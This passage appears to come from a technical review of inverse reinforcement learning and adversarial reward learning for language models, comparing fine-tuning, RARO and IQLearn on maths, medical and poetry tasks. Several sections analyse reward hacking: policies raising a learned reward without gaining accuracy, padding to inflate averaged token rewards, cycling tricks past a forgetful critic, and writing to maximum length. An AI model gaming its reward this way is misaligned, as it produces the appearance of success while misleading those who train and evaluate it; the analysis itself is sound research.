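| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
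| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The sparse reward beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine rows. It won by 14 to 16 points on GSM8K. It won the other four by less than 2 points, and the confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so those wins are weak evidence. The outcome reward did best in every row.

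Even the large gap on GSM8K is hard to interpret, because the comparison does not include the models' scores before training. Fine-tuning can make a capable model worse. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 44.2% to 42.3% on DeepMath after Cai and colleagues fine-tuned it, although that drop is within the margin of error.

### When the learned reward rises but accuracy does not

With the dense reward, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% on GSM8K, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning, the largest such drop in the table. Fanconi and colleagues found that the learned reward sometimes rose during training without a lasting gain in accuracy, mostly with the denser rewards. They attribute this to the discriminator misjudging individual tokens.

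Averaging over tokens could also have contributed. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens. The first 80 get a reward of 1 each, and the last 20, which follow a mistake, get −2 each, so the average is 0.4. If the model adds 100 tokens of harmless restatement that get 1 each, the average rises to 0.7, even though the mistake is still there. With the sparse reward, padding helps only if it raises the score of the last token. The study does not record whether the policies padded their solutions.

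This failure differs from the one Fu and colleagues suspected in the houses. A trapped learner's reward levels off, but here the learned reward kept rising, which looks more like a wrong optimum. However, the discriminator was changing throughout, so the scores along the rising curve come from different rewards. Confirming a wrong optimum would require scoring good and bad solutions with the same frozen discriminator.

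The dense reward carried some information about correctness. Given one correct and one incorrect solution from the policy trained on this reward, the dense discriminator scored the correct one higher 71% of the time. The sparse discriminator did so 70% of the time on solutions from its own policy. When the researchers planted a single error in a correct solution, the dense reward dropped most sharply within one token of the error 48% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A reward can evidently pass both tests and still train a poor policy, just as rewards in the maze could look accurate on one sample of moves and mislead a learner elsewhere.

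### Comparing the model's answer with the expert's

Cai and colleagues used demonstrations that contain only questions and final answers, with no reasoning. In their method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic reads the expert's answer and the policy's answer in random order, reasons about them, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic labels its answer as the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

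When a policy imitates perfectly, an ordinary discriminator must choose at random between two equally good answers, so the policy receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random. If the critic can rate them as a tie, the policy receives 0.6 every time. In training on DeepMath, the critic came to rate about 70% of cases as ties.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two maths tasks. For poetry, it shows how often GPT-5, acting as judge, chose the model's poem over a published one.

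| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reward from a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

The poetry result is the most useful for judging rewards learned from demonstrations, because poems have no answer key. However, it depends on GPT-5's judgment of the poems, and both the rewards and the scores oscillated during training.

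RARO also provides direct evidence that models exploit a forgetful critic. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a replay buffer of all past answers. When the researchers removed the buffer in a test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. They think the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. Eventually the critic called everything a tie, so every answer got the same reward. Accuracy was 41.3% with the buffer and 35.4% without it, about the same as fine-tuning (35.7%). These figures come from each run's best checkpoint on validation questions, so they probably understate the collapse.

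### Learning without a discriminator

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested IRL as a replacement for fine-tuning. Their main method, a version of IQLearn, has no discriminator and needs no text from the model during training. For each expert token, it minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ (log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s'))²,

where V is the soft value function, calculated from the model's own output scores. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The second links each token's probability to the values of the text before and after it, so later tokens influence earlier ones. Setting λ to zero gives fine-tuning again.

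This raised the test BLEU score of Google's PaLM 2 on English-to-German translation from 32.3 to 34.6. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations, and λ was chosen on separate data. The gains were smaller on summaries and maths problems, but the model's answers were more varied than after fine-tuning.

The same researchers had much more trouble with GAIL. With T5, a family of smaller models, they had to start from an already fine-tuned model. With PaLM 2, they found GAIL very hard to stabilise. Part of the trouble was the bias towards staying alive, because a language model can end its text at any point. Negative rewards can teach it to stop at once. With the positive reward −log(1 − D), the model often wrote up to the maximum length, and its summaries got worse. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss helped.

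IQLearn's reward is the expression in brackets above, log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s'). In a version that also trained on some of the model's own text, the total reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality and 0.43 with the BLEU score, but only 0.17 with correctness on GSM8K. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that maths is harder because correctness depends only on the final number.

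They did not train another model on this reward, and the formula suggests that doing so would gain little on the same task. The last two terms are potential-based shaping with −V as the potential, so they leave the best policy unchanged. Under the maximum-entropy model, the best policy for the remaining term, log π, is π itself. A new model that learned perfectly from the frozen reward would therefore have the same policy as the old one.

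### Reusing the reward on another model

These three studies each trained a policy on a reward that was being learned at the same time. Afterwards, the researchers used the reward only to choose among finished answers, if they used it at all. None of the studies froze the reward and trained a fresh model on it.

Fanconi and colleagues came closest to a transfer test. They used discriminators built on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to pick the best of 16 solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The picks were 1.9 to 13.0 points more accurate than a random pick in all 18 combinations of discriminator, training data and test questions. When RARO's critic chose among 16 answers from RARO's own 7-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. According to Cai and colleagues, an earlier study by Sun and van der Schaar also used a classifier learned from demonstrations to pick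 the best of several answers.

Picking the best of 16 answers is a much gentler test of a learned reward than retraining on it. Picking can make any particular answer at most 16 times as likely as before, while retraining has no such limit. A loophole that turns up once in 100,000 answers therefore remains rare when picking the best of 16.

A fresh language model would also differ from the new policies in earlier retraining tests, because it would start as another copy of a pretrained model rather than from random parameters. It would often find good answers early, but a frozen discriminator may score its first attempts inaccurately. The buffers in Fanconi and colleagues' method hold only the last 50 batches, and training ran for 400 steps, so by the end the discriminator had probably stopped training on the pretrained model's early mistakes. RARO keeps every past answer, which should help,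 but its critic learned to judge answers with the expert's answer beside them. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may favour very different answers at different points in training, so the result could depend on when the engineer freezes it.

If a fresh model did get stuck, expert resets would be far easier than with a robot. When a question has a demonstration, an engineer can put the language model in any state the expert visited by pasting in the expert's solution up to that point.
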